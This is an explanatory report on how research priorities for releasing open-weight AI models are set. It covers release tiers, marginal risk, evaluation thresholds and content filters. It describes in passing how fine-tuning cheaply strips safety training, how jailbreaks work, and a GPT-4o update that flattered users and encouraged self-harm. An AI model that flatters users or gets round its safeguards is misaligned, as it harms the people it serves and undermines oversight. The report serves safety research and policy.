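# Research agendas and priority setting for the responsible release of open-weight AI models

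## Open-weight models and how research priorities are set

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download, run and change. Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and other companies have regularly published such models since 2023, and the strongest now trail the best commercial systems by a few months. Since 2024, researchers, companies, governments and civil society groups have set out what they think people must learn or build before a company can responsibly release a powerful model's weights. Many have done so in research agendas, which are published lists of questions to answer or tools to build. The agendas overlap, but their priorities differ.

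### What a download permits

Weights are the numbers inside a model that turn an input into an output. Training sets these numbers, which then hold what the model has learned. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's permission or knowledge. They can also train it further on data they choose (fine-tuning), alter it in other ways, and share the altered copy.

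Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is the leading open-weight model at the end of 2026. According to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026), it has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses about 104 billion of them at a time. Moonshot first offered the model through its own apps and its API, which lets other companies' software send requests to it, and then published the weights in early November. The download page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists a licence specific to the model. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 is a closed model, which people can use only through a service that Anthropic or a hosting company runs.

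Anyone may use, study, modify and share an open source AI system, and its makers must release more than the weights, disclosing enough of what went into it for others to do so properly. In *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) defined open source AI as weights plus training data and code, and gave OLMo, from the research institute Ai2, as an example. The industry uses the term much more loosely. For *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, checked sixteen notable "open" releases and found that none came with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. With only the weights, outside researchers can test and change a model, but they cannot rerun its training or see what it learned from.

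### Release as a range of options

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sets out six levels of access to AI systems, whereas arguments about "open versus closed" tend to treat release as a binary choice. The paper uses systems that developers announced between 2018 and 2022.

| Level | What outsiders can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Read whatever the developer chooses to announce | DeepMind's Gopher |
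| Gradual or staged | Use the parts that the developer has opened so far | OpenAI's GPT-2 |
| Hosted | Enter requests on the developer's own interface | Midjourney |
| Cloud or API | Send requests from their own software, sometimes fine-tune | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | Run and change the model on their own machines | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Do all of that with the training data, code and documentation too | BigScience's BLOOM |

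Moving down the table makes auditing and outside research easier but risks harder to control. Staged release doesn't quite fit with the other levels because it is a way of moving from one level to another. In 2019 OpenAI published GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months while it and outside partners studied possible harms. Stability AI tried something similar in 2022 with its image generator Stable Diffusion. It offered a hosted version first, but the weights leaked twelve days later. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment to which over 100 experts contributed, has a similar table with seven levels. It omits staged release, separates API access with fine-tuning from API access without it, and distinguishes fully open systems from those whose licences restrict use.

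A developer can also release some components and withhold others. Solaiman sorted the components into the model itself, the material outsiders need to analyse its risks (such as evaluation results or a description of the training data), and the material they need to replicate it. Developers can also limit weight downloads to approved applicants. Solaiman judged this restriction technically unreliable, because recipients can pass the files to colleagues, but still somewhat useful as a barrier.

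Releasing a model's weights does not give everyone access to it, because access also depends on hardware, money and technical skill. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) draws this distinction and calculates that running Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, took at least eight high-end Nvidia chips costing about $200,000, even in a compressed format. Kimi K3.1 Pro is about seven times larger. Stored at one byte per parameter, it would fill 2.8 terabytes, or roughly twenty of the larger chips that the paper priced at $32,000 each, not counting servers or electricity. Most people will therefore rent machines or use a copy hosted by someone else. The barrier falls with time, however. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that models small enough for consumer graphics chips match frontier performance within a year or less.

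### Benefits, and why risk management is different

Supporters of open-weight models claim benefits mostly for research, cost, competition and user control. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that some research on a model's inner mechanisms needs direct access to its parameters, which an API does not give. Outsiders can also check a developer's claims independently. The framework comes from Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.ai, a Chinese company that has an interest in release because it makes the GLM models. But the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, largely agrees on these points. Users can host an open-weight model privately and adapt it, and no provider can later change or withdraw it.

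AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, compared the prices of pairs of models on hacking tasks that both models solved every time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, while Z.ai's GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In another pair, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. Attackers benefit from the lower prices too.

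Competition is harder to measure. According to Mozilla, eight of the ten most used models in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, had open weights, but OpenRouter is only one channel. In Mozilla's developer survey, 79% of respondents used open models and 71% used closed ones, so many used both. Open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, which Mozilla attributes to tooling. That figure deserves some weight because it is unfavorable to open models and Mozilla campaigns for open technology.

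*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes four features of open-weight models that make their risks harder to manage. The first involves content filters, separate programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs. The developer of a closed model runs these filters on its own servers, but users can switch off any filters shipped with open weights.

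Users can also change the weights. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but further training can undo this. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for under $200 of computing. The same paper notes that another team did something comparable to a closed model through its fine-tuning API, so the weakness is not unique to open weights. But it is far cheaper to exploit when the weights are public, and the developer cannot cut off access afterwards. Designing safeguards that survive such tampering is a separate field of research.

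Copies of an open-weight model stay public even if its developer withdraws it. When outside testers found in April 2025 that an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the earlier version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which the company could not recall and which people were downloading over three million times a month. Sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which stops many casual users, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, but not a determined one who finds another copy. Nobody can make users install fixes, either.

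Finally, nobody can centrally monitor how open-weight models are used. The developer of a closed model can check who its customers are, look for patterns of abuse and ban accounts, but a developer that has released its model's weights does not know who is running the model or for what purpose. This hampers research as much as enforcement, because researchers need data on actual uses and harms to do a cost-benefit analysis, and those data are scarce for open-weight models.

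How much the risks of open-weight models should count against a particular release depends on its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already allow. Small additions can accumulate over many releases, and experts disagree about how to measure them.

Tse and colleagues add two qualifications. They expect misuse of the largest models to come mainly from well-resourced actors, at least at first, because these models need so much hardware. They also leave the risk of humans losing control of AI systems out of their framework because they see no substantial evidence that releasing weights worsens it. Both judgments are provisional, and the hardware argument weakens as smaller models catch up.

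### Where open-weight models stand in late 2026

The Chinese companies Moonshot (Kimi), Z.ai (GLM), DeepSeek, and Alibaba (Qwen) make most of the strongest open-weight models. Chinese developers built seven of the eight open-weight models in OpenRouter's August top ten. The leading American entry is Ergo, whose weights Amazon published on December 1, 2026.

Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), dated December 3, gives the most recent general measure of the gap between open-weight and closed models. It uses an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that scores models from different years on a common scale. For each open-weight model, Raschka counted the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. Claude Fable 5.2 led the closed models with 368 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days before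 the count, and Ergo scored 323, a level first reached by a closed model 177 days before. The lag depends on the date of counting, since Kimi's was 64 days when its weights came out and grows daily until somebody releases a better open-weight model. Closed developers may also have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private.

Other measures give longer gaps. In May, Epoch AI used its own index to estimate an average gap of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, a forum analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on benchmarks with public questions and 8 to 10 months on those with private questions, possibly because developers can tune models, deliberately or not, to public questions. The forum analysis and Raschka's count also differ on the trend. The forum analysis found the gap at its smallest around the release of DeepSeek R1 in January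 2025, whereas Raschka's count put R1 130 days behind at launch, further than either Llama 3.1 before it or Kimi K3 after it. An estimate of three to ten months, depending on the test, is therefore safer than "about three months", which summarizes only one index. Casper and colleagues worked from estimates of 6 to 12 months, so their agenda assumed somewhat more time than the latest general indices suggest.

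Estimates of the lag are closer together for hacking ability, which worries governments most immediately. Epoch AI estimated a lag of 6 to 7 months in October 2026, with GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model. AISI had put it at 4 to 7 months in July, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which AISI published on December 8, compares the two models on three new cyber ranges, simulated networks where a model must carry out a multi-step attack by itself. Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June, five months before Kimi's weights became public. Neither model completed the hardest range.

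AISI concluded that the gap between open and closed models had broadly held while the capability of openly available models had risen. A steady lag is therefore only partly reassuring. It gives defenders a few months to use the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses before similar abilities circulate without safeguards. A research agenda whose questions take three years to answer will not help with the next release, though it may help with later ones.

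### Where priorities come from

Research priorities for open-weight models come from expert meetings, technical papers with many authors, company release decisions, and government inquiries or funding, each of which is documented differently.

At a convening, organisers bring together people from several fields and write up what they agree on. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is a broad example, in which safer open-weight models are one topic among many. It calls managing the risks of open-weight models an "area of mutual interest" because the models cross borders and no single developer can control them. The weakness of this method is that the choice of participants influences the result.

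A many-author paper that works through the literature can be much more exact. Casper and colleagues, a group of 22 from universities, nonprofits, companies and AISI, describe 16 open problems. To be this exact, they limit their scope to safeguards that use machine learning methods and have distinct implications for open-weight models.

Companies often reveal their priorities without publishing a list of them. For example, Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot removed hacking material from the model's training data before releasing the weights. Giving up some capability is stronger evidence of a company's priorities than a statement of concern, but outsiders cannot see which other precautions the company considered and rejected.

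Governments fund some of the research they use to decide whether to regulate. In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency of the Commerce Department, examined models with widely available weights. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* reports that the agency found the evidence did not yet justify restrictions and recommended that government build the capacity to monitor the models and act as they improved. AISI's repeated measurements are the kind of monitoring this recommendation calls for, although a different government funds them.

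These routes overlap. Tse and colleagues wrote their framework partly inside a company that releases models, and drew on workshops in Paris and Shanghai. Stephen Casper gave them feedback. Four of Casper's co-authors worked at AISI, and two others, Rishi Bommasani and Dan Hendrycks, had written with Solaiman about access. When the same problem appears in several agendas, it is therefore weaker confirmation than if the same number of independent groups had identified it.

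Most agendas also list their questions without ranking them, so a reader has to infer urgency from order, emphasis and money. Order is a poor guide, because it may reflect something other than urgency. Casper and colleagues arrange their 16 problems by the stages of a model's life, from training data to monitoring after release, which is why data filtering comes first. Emphasis is more useful, and three of their five groups of problems concern tampering. But a topic left out may still matter. They exclude incident reporting and checks on customers' identities as beyond their scope, while stating that such measures may still be crucial. Money and staff time are firmer evidence, because an organisation that spends them on one question cannot spend them on another. For example, AISI has tracked the hacking abilities of advanced models since 2023, and its first public estimate of the open-weight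 gap covered only those abilities.

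## Policy questions: the Carnegie list and the tiered-release proposal

In late April 2024 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, held several days of talks about open models at the Rockefeller Foundation's Bellagio Center in Italy. Eighteen people signed the resulting paper, *Beyond Open vs. Closed* (Bateman, Baer and colleagues, 2024), which came out that July. It lists seven points on which the signatories saw agreement forming and seventeen questions for further research and debate. Many of the questions are about who should decide on the release of a powerful model, and on what evidence.

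### Who met at Bellagio and what they agreed on

The signatories included one employee each from Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Hugging Face. Others came from universities, the RAND Corporation, the Partnership on AI, and EleutherAI, a research group that publishes its own open models. Janet Napolitano, a former US secretary of homeland security, and four people from Carnegie also signed. Nobody from a Chinese developer or a serving government signed. The absence of Chinese developers matters more now that Chinese companies make most of the strongest open-weight models. Bateman and colleagues say the points are not commitments by the signatories or their employers.

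The group's first point is that open and closed models both have legitimate roles and will continue to coexist. A small number of models, mostly future ones, may still be dangerous enough to need a more restricted release. For these, the group recommended "precautionary friction", which means opening access in stages or giving outsiders limited access for particular purposes before publishing the weights. The second and third points are that publishing weights is only one part of openness, and that it tends to magnify both the good and the harm a model can do, though actual cases often depart from that tendency. The seventh is that open models should not be treated as if they were open-source software, whose code people can inspect far more fully.

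The other three points concern release decisions. The group wanted developers to weigh marginal risk against marginal benefit, with more testing for more capable models. It found no compelling evidence that a major company had released an open model it clearly should have withheld, but called this judgment tentative because nobody knew how to assess a model's overall impact. It also said that release decisions depend partly on how much risk the decision-maker will tolerate. This is a value judgment, but the group still expected decision-makers to be consistent, consider more than profit and explain their reasoning publicly.

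### The seventeen questions

Bateman and colleagues arranged the questions under five headings and did not rank them. Six of the questions are mainly empirical, six concern who should decide and how, two depend on values, and three are a mixture.

| Subject | Question, in short | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits and risks | 1. How much does releasing weights change a model's benefits and harms? | Empirical |
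| | 2. Should people try to agree on one classification and ranking of benefits and harms? | Values |
| | 3. How can diffuse effects, such as accidents, get more attention? | Empirical |
| | 4. How can governance allow for rapid change in the industry? | Authority |
| Better data | 5. Which evaluations do people need, and why? | Mixed |
| | 6. What will better evaluations achieve? | Empirical |
| | 7. How well do monitoring and enforcement after release work? | Empirical |
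| | 8. What part should government play in evaluation? | Authority |
| Thresholds and risk tolerance | 9. How well do early risk thresholds work? | Empirical |
| | 10. Should thresholds use numbers, words or both? | Mixed |
| | 11. What other ways of reducing risk are there? | Empirical |
| Domestic governance | 12. How should companies and governments divide responsibility? | Authority |
| | 13. Which existing measures need more research, expansion or restraint? | Mixed |
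| | 14. How can governance gain both expertise and public participation? | Authority |
| International governance | 15. Which matters belong at the international level? | Authority |
| | 16. How can countries get past rivalry and deadlock? | Authority |
| | 17. How should richer countries engage responsibly with poorer ones? | Values |

Much of the list depends on question 1: "How important is model weight release in shaping a foundation model's benefits ..." (A foundation model is a general-purpose model that others build on.) If the answer is "not very", rules aimed at weights have the wrong target. Question 9 is "How effective are early efforts to define and enforce risk thresholds?" These thresholds are levels of danger, set by a company in advance, at which it must add protections or hold a model back. Question 8, "What is the proper role of government in foundation model evaluation?",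 can't be settled by experiment, although evidence about how competent government testers are would help.

Participants disagreed about whether better tests could settle Question 6, which looks purely technical. Some hoped that such tests would show how close a model is to a danger zone, while others expected people to keep disputing where the danger zone lies, however good the tests became.

### What has happened to the questions since

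Nobody has answered question 1. In 2024 Bateman and colleagues noted that the safety advantages of closed models were partly theoretical, because companies monitored their users unevenly and disclosed little about it, while the evidence for many benefits of open models was anecdotal. Two years later Casper and colleagues still called it unclear how much extra risk open-weight models pose compared with closed ones. *Openness as Antidote*, from the Institute of Global Politics, reports a recent example of a benefit: Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model to analyse and contain an intrusion into its platform after it had failed to do so with closed American models. This incident shows that the benefit can be real and urgent, but not how often it arises.

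There has been little progress on Question 7, which concerns monitoring after release, for open-weight models. Tse and colleagues call the methods underdeveloped. They suggest indirect signals, such as watching for abuse of comparable closed models and inspecting the modified copies that people post publicly. Neither would reveal what someone does with a private copy.

Companies have done much more about risk thresholds. Only a few had published any when the Bellagio group met, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes frameworks from twelve companies. The thresholds do affect what companies do. In 2025, several developers strengthened their safeguards because tests had set off early warnings or could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold. It is harder to say whether the thresholds work well, because no standard external audit exists and most companies define them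 in words. Tse and colleagues add that nobody has yet set out thresholds specific to open-weight models.

They answer question 10 with a holistic judgment. They consider where people will run the model, who might misuse it, and what it can do after a skilled attacker has retrained it, and they weigh these against society's capacity to absorb harm. By this reasoning, an open-weight model becomes unacceptable at a lower level of capability than a closed one, and the same model could be acceptable one year and unacceptable in another. This approach is sensible, but two careful assessors could apply it and disagree.

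In 2024, the issue behind question 8 was whether governments could test models at all. AISI has since shown that at least one government can, and the debate has shifted to which models a government should review. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) wrote in August that the Trump administration's voluntary safety review apparently excluded open-weight models. A common defence for excluding them is that review is pointless when users can remove the guardrails. MacCarthy replies that closed models have the same weakness to a lesser degree. A better reply is that reviewers can test the model with its guardrails already removed.

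Question 11 has had the most new work. The Bellagio group mentioned safeguards that are harder to remove, kill switches, and stronger defences against biological and cyber attack. Researchers have since added data filtering and ways to separate dangerous abilities into parts that a developer can withhold, and at least one Chinese company has carried out a major release in stages. How well these methods work is a technical matter for the later agendas.

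### Were the two camps converging?

Bateman and colleagues wrote that the debate no longer split into rigid "pro-open" and "anti-open" camps, and that the remaining dispute was over where to draw lines in particular cases. The companies' statements of July 2026 partly support this. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had never advocated a ban and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". On the other side, the industry letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". Google and OpenAI, whose main products are closed, signed it.

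But there was also evidence against convergence that month. On July 22, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) described the two companies as jointly opposed to researchers, startups and advocates of open models. A few days later OpenAI signed the letter, which left Anthropic as the only frontier lab to decline, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). OpenAI appeared on both sides within a week, so it may not belong to a camp, but it has hardly joined a consensus either. Some US officials were also reportedly considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Rivalry between states had reopened the all-or-nothing question, which the Bellagio group had thought was closed.

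The convergence was real but limited to general points. Most of the companies now accept that open-weight models will exist and that some models carry serious risks. But the letter does not name any capability that would make a model too dangerous to release, while Amodei wants mandatory testing of every sufficiently capable model. The Bellagio paper could record agreement partly because it did not define which models are too dangerous to release.

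### The tiered-release proposal

*Beyond the Binary*, dated July 30, 2025 and posted as a preprint in February 2026, proposes that developers open a model only as far as they can show it to be safe. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), researchers at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, illustrate the lack of a common standard by comparing two models from May 2025. Anthropic flagged its closed model Claude Opus 4 as potentially high-risk for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anyone could download DeepSeek's updated R1, which scored higher on general benchmarks. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that those benchmarks do not match Anthropic's undisclosed measures of risk, so the comparison shows inconsistent practice, not that R1 was equally dangerous.

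The tiered-release proposal describes four kinds of access but neither numbers the tiers nor defines the borders between them. Most models would stay open to everyone. If a frontier model exceeds a safety threshold but has clear scientific value, credentialed researchers could download it, much as approved scientists get access to sensitive medical data from UK Biobank. A sandbox, or controlled environment, would let people experiment with a model without obtaining its weights. Some future models might fit none of these three categories, and their developers would not release them.

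A model would move between tiers based on tests against specific threat scenarios, such as a cyberattack or the making of a pathogen. Özcan and colleagues suggest that developers present the results in a safety case, a format that AISI has worked on. A safety case makes a precise claim about a model, gives evidence for it, and explains how the evidence supports the claim. The Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* later restated the principle, with few restrictions for models below certain risk levels and "progressively stronger evidence" required for more advanced ones. Neither document gives a test score, an acceptable probability of harm or a required level of confidence. They leave those to safety institutes.

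Özcan and colleagues ask developers to assess risk by the best available standards before every release and to have a staged-release plan ready. They also want developers to pay for the vetting and infrastructure that restricted access requires, and to put more effort into helping people use existing open models than into publishing ever more powerful ones. They do not want companies to withdraw models already released, and they think a credible standard would rate many of these as low-risk.

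They want evaluators to work closely with specialists in biology, chemistry and infrastructure, and to document testing methods and thresholds that institutes in different countries can share. They base this on two reports on AI and biological weapons, from the US National Academies and RAND. Both found that AI could not yet create a biological threat without substantial human expertise, but the reports examined different kinds of tools and conveyed very different degrees of urgency. Thresholds based on each could therefore differ considerably.

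Governments would set up teams to detect AI-enabled attacks, build systems for reporting incidents, run exercises that simulate misuse of open-weight models, and tighten control over sensitive biological data and laboratory equipment. These measures would help whether or not the tiered system works, because they also protect against models whose developers ignore it.

### One model in the tiers

Before a company publishes the weights of a model with strong programming and biology skills, its evaluators must first decide which attackers they are worried about. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* (Zhang, 2026) recommends doing this before testing begins, by specifying an attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. For example, the evaluators might choose a small group with some laboratory training, $50,000 and six months.

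Evaluators test the model as the company built it, and it refuses dangerous requests. They then retrain it to remove the refusals, a test that Tse and colleagues recommend for any open-weight release. The altered model is no better at hacking than models already available, but it guides testers through a step in growing a virus that most of them had failed without it. The company cannot make a safety case for open download, because retraining removed the model's only safeguard.

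The next option is to let approved researchers download the model. This decision depends partly on evidence about the researchers, since a single leak would amount to a full release. If the evaluators consider even a small chance of a leak too high, the company can offer a sandbox instead. Outside scientists can then study how the model behaves, but they can't do research that requires access to the weights.

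Now suppose the company trains a new version without the hazardous virology material. Testers spend three months trying to restore the missing ability and fail. The company writes a new safety case, and the model moves up to open download. Somebody still has to decide whether three months was long enough and whether the imagined attacker was the right one, and that decision is final.

Tse and colleagues propose a similar three-zone scheme. They would release a "green" model fully, restrict or stage the release of a "yellow" one and suspend the release of a "red" one. A green model must pose a "broadly acceptable" risk even in maliciously altered versions. This condition is more explicit than any in *Beyond the Binary*, but it still isn't measurable. Their real example of staging is Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Security partners evaluated the model first, then Z.ai widened access through an API and published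 the weights after completing its safety evaluations. Z.ai both co-wrote the framework and decided to publish the weights.

### Who has to prove what

The main objection to the tiered proposal is that no agreed test exists for "demonstrated safety", and better tests may not fully solve the problem. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a machine learning professor who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can reveal that a model is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". In the same month, Zhang recounts, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic warned that clearly ruling out the next danger level might soon be "difficult or impossible". Opus 4.6 is a closed model from a company with extensive testing resources. A developer of open weights would have to rule out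 more, because it must also consider every way others could alter the model.

When tests are inconclusive, how widely a model is released depends on who bears the burden of proof. Requiring developers to prove safety may keep the most capable models in the restricted tiers indefinitely, including some that would have done no harm. If critics must prove danger instead, those models will be released openly, and proof of danger may come only after the weights have spread.

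The July 2026 industry letter is closer to the second rule. Its signatories support testing, but they want "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms" and object to the assumption that closed systems are safer by default. The objection is reasonable, since closed models can also leak or fail unseen. But waiting for demonstrated harm suits products that a company can recall, and open weights can't be recalled. Harm is also harder to demonstrate because there is little data on how people use open-weight models. Özcan and colleagues argue that the absence of catastrophic misuse so far is not evidence of safety.

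*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues more generally against demanding too much evidence before regulating. It notes that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries called for more evidence to delay action, and it recommends that early regulation concentrate on producing the missing evidence. The Bellagio group had foreseen the same tactic in its discussion of question 6 and concluded that institutions must be able to decide despite persistent gaps in knowledge. Critics of strict rules, in turn, suspect that established companies will use safety requirements to keep out competitors. Both concerns are reasonable, but neither settles where the burden of proof should lie.

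Amodei proposes to let the answer "emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance". This would work when the results are clear, but when they are unclear, as with Opus 4.6, someone must still have chosen a default beforehand.

OpenAI reasoned about gpt-oss in terms of marginal risk in 2025. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, object that a standard based on marginal risk ties the release decision to "a moving target", because every release raises the baseline for the next. Suppose a rule lets each new model raise a novice's chance of completing some dangerous task by two percentage points over what existing models allow. Ten releases could take that chance from 10% to 30% without anyone breaking the rule.

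The same article offers only a partial answer. It accepts that no shared standard exists and expects one to develop slowly, from voluntary efforts towards binding law. The earlier *Beyond the Binary* placed the burden of proof on developers, stating that a model nobody can release safely "must not be released at all". Neither paper specifies how much proof is enough, or what should happen to capable models in the years before a standard exists.

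For a small set of very capable models, irreversibility is a good reason to put the burden of proof on the developer, who can delay publishing the weights but cannot take them back afterwards. The argument is weaker when a rival is about to publish something equivalent. Özcan and colleagues note that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks of gpt-oss, without presenting comparable evaluations. If only cautious companies accepted the burden of proof, it would delay their models but do little to keep the capability out of circulation.

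## The Columbia Convening's agenda: safety tools for people who deploy open models

Most people who build products with an open-weight model did not train it themselves. They download it, build a tutoring app or a customer-service chatbot on it, and then have to keep the product from harming anyone. On November 19, 2024, Mozilla and Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics brought over 45 people to San Francisco to work out which safety tools these developers lack. The participants took it for granted that open models were already in use, whereas the Bellagio group had asked who should decide on a release.

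### The two convenings

This was the second Columbia Convening. At the first, in February 2024, more than 40 people discussed what "open" should mean for AI. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024) distinguished the model (its data, code and weights) from the system people use, which adds an interface, standing instructions, hardware and often a content filter. The paper treated safeguards as an attribute of the system, and the second convening started from that view.

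Before the convening, twelve participants spent six weeks writing a 40-page background paper. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) then published the proceedings, which contain a research agenda with five directions, a map of existing and missing safety tools, and a survey of content filters with a plan for improving them. An update in April 2025 added newer products but did not change the main findings. The agenda was also written with the French government in mind, which co-sponsored the event and was preparing its AI Action Summit for February 2025.

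Employees of Meta, Google DeepMind, Mistral, Cohere and Nvidia attended, as did critics of the industry such as the AI Now Institute. The participant list in Mozilla's *A different take on AI safety* includes nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic or a Chinese developer. The organisers were not neutral. The series grew out of an October 2023 open letter, with over 1,800 signatories, that called openness "an antidote not a poison" for AI safety, according to Columbia IGP's *IGP and Mozilla Host Columbia Convening*. Few people who disagreed are likely to have come, although David Krueger, the critic of current safety tests, did attend.

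### Safety as a property of the system

François and colleagues argue that safety is a property of the whole system at least as much as of the model inside it. A request to write a message in a bank's name looks the same to a model whether it comes from the bank or a fraudster, but the company running the service may know who sent it. How much error is tolerable also depends on the use, since a mistake that is harmless in a classroom could injure a hospital patient. They conclude that nobody can vouch for a system's safety without specifying what it is for.

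They expect openness to help, partly for the familiar reasons of research access and user control. One of their examples is Gemma Scope, a set of tools that Google DeepMind published for studying the inner workings of its Gemma 2 models. With open models, developers can also see the probabilities behind a model's outputs, which some accuracy measures require and some closed services withhold.

The paper also argues by analogy to security tools. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has written that publishing these tools helps defenders more than attackers, who will often get hold of them anyway. That last assumption holds for most open-weight models, because comparable ones are already public, but it would not hold for the first open model with some dangerous ability.

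François and colleagues concentrated on accidents, careless deployment and deliberate misuse by people with little skill. They included simple jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules) but excluded skilled attackers, poisoned training data and hidden backdoors. They also excluded the initial training of models, except for the removal of child sexual abuse material from image datasets. They justify this scope by arguing that casual abuse, premature deployment and the mistakes of well-meaning developers account for many of today's most pressing risks. That is plausible, but the study they cite for it found that evaluations cover social harms poorly. It did not count how often each kind of harm occurs.

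### How a content filter works

Suppose a developer builds a homework helper on an open-weight model. When a pupil sends a message, an input filter checks it against the developer's policy, which might forbid sexual content and advice on self-harm. If the message breaks the policy, the app returns a stock refusal without passing the message to the model. Otherwise the model writes an answer, and an output filter checks the answer before the pupil sees it.

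The filters are usually AI models themselves, often much smaller than the model they guard so that users don't wait long for a reply. Developers can use a slower, better filter when no user is waiting, for instance when they clean training data or search old logs for problems. François and colleagues suggest Meta's Llama Guard with 1 billion parameters for live use and Google's ShieldGemma with 27 billion for offline tasks.

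Developers can set the blocking threshold on many filters. A stricter threshold catches more harmful messages (higher recall), but a smaller share of the blocked messages tends to be harmful (lower precision). It is easy to underestimate how low precision can be when harmful messages are rare. If one message in a thousand is harmful, a filter that catches 90% of the harmful messages and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones has a precision of about 8%. Out of a million messages, it blocks 900 harmful ones and 9,990 harmless ones.

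Filters also make more errors on some kinds of text than others. Early versions of Perspective API, Google's service for scoring online comments, rated comments as more toxic if they contained words like "Black", "Muslim" or "gay", because those words often appeared in abusive comments in its training data. Filters also add delay and use memory, which matters on a cheap phone. A stock refusal can itself do harm in some high-risk situations.

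Of the twenty filters and related tools in the convening's survey, thirteen worked only in English and eighteen gave no explanation for their decisions. One could process images and none could process sound or video, although Roblox had separately published a filter for voice chat. François and colleagues want filters for more languages and media, thresholds and policies that developers can adjust, and explanations of why a filter blocked something. They also propose a "cookbook" of practical steps, because developers without a safety team often don't know where to start.

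### The same answer, scored in two languages

Later evidence suggests that adding languages to a filter's list of features won't be enough. In *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, Pakzad and Nissani tested three filters that accept a developer-written policy. They wrote 30 questions that asylum seekers or the officials interviewing them might ask, translated each question into Farsi, and put all 60 to three language models. Each filter then judged the 180 answers twice, once against an English policy and once against the same policy in Farsi.

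The language of the policy should have made no difference, but a filter called Glider changed its score by at least two points on a five-point scale in 78 of the 180 cases. A filter based on OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, which only passes or fails an answer, changed its result in about 27. The third filter, FlowJudge, changed its score by two points only three times, but mainly because it scored nearly every answer highly. It gave one model's Farsi answers an average of about 4.7 out of 5, while a human reviewer gave them 3.6.

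The explanations were no more reliable. One of Glider's explanations criticised an answer for terms that did not appear in it, and another relied on a baseless assumption that the user was Syrian. The test was small, with one human reviewer and a single run for two of the filters, but it is a reason for caution about the convening's request for filters that explain themselves, because a filter can give a fluent reason that is false.

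One of Pakzad and Nissani's examples also shows why a general list of forbidden topics is not enough. Advising someone to contact their country's embassy is normally harmless, but for a political refugee it could lead to arrest or deportation.

### Communities, shared tools, agents and neglected harms

People with first-hand experience of such dangers seldom write safety policies. In the agenda's direction on participation, François and colleagues therefore propose research on how affected communities can contribute to datasets, testing and incident reports without becoming unpaid labour. Paying them could reduce participation, as studies have found it can with blood donation. François and colleagues also want ways to adapt a model with small amounts of local data.

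*From Evaluation to Guardrails* (2026) describes a working example. Native speakers from the group Respond Crisis Translation scored 120 pairs of asylum scenarios across English, Farsi, Arabic, Sorani Kurdish and Pashto, and Pakzad's team wrote filter rules based on the recurring failures, such as unsafe referrals. Some of the rules concern facts that a filter can't check from text alone, such as whether a charity exists or a law is current. At a conference in June 2026, 35 people compared filters with and without web search. The filters' verdicts agreed 90% of the time, but in one case the filter with search caught an error that the other missed.

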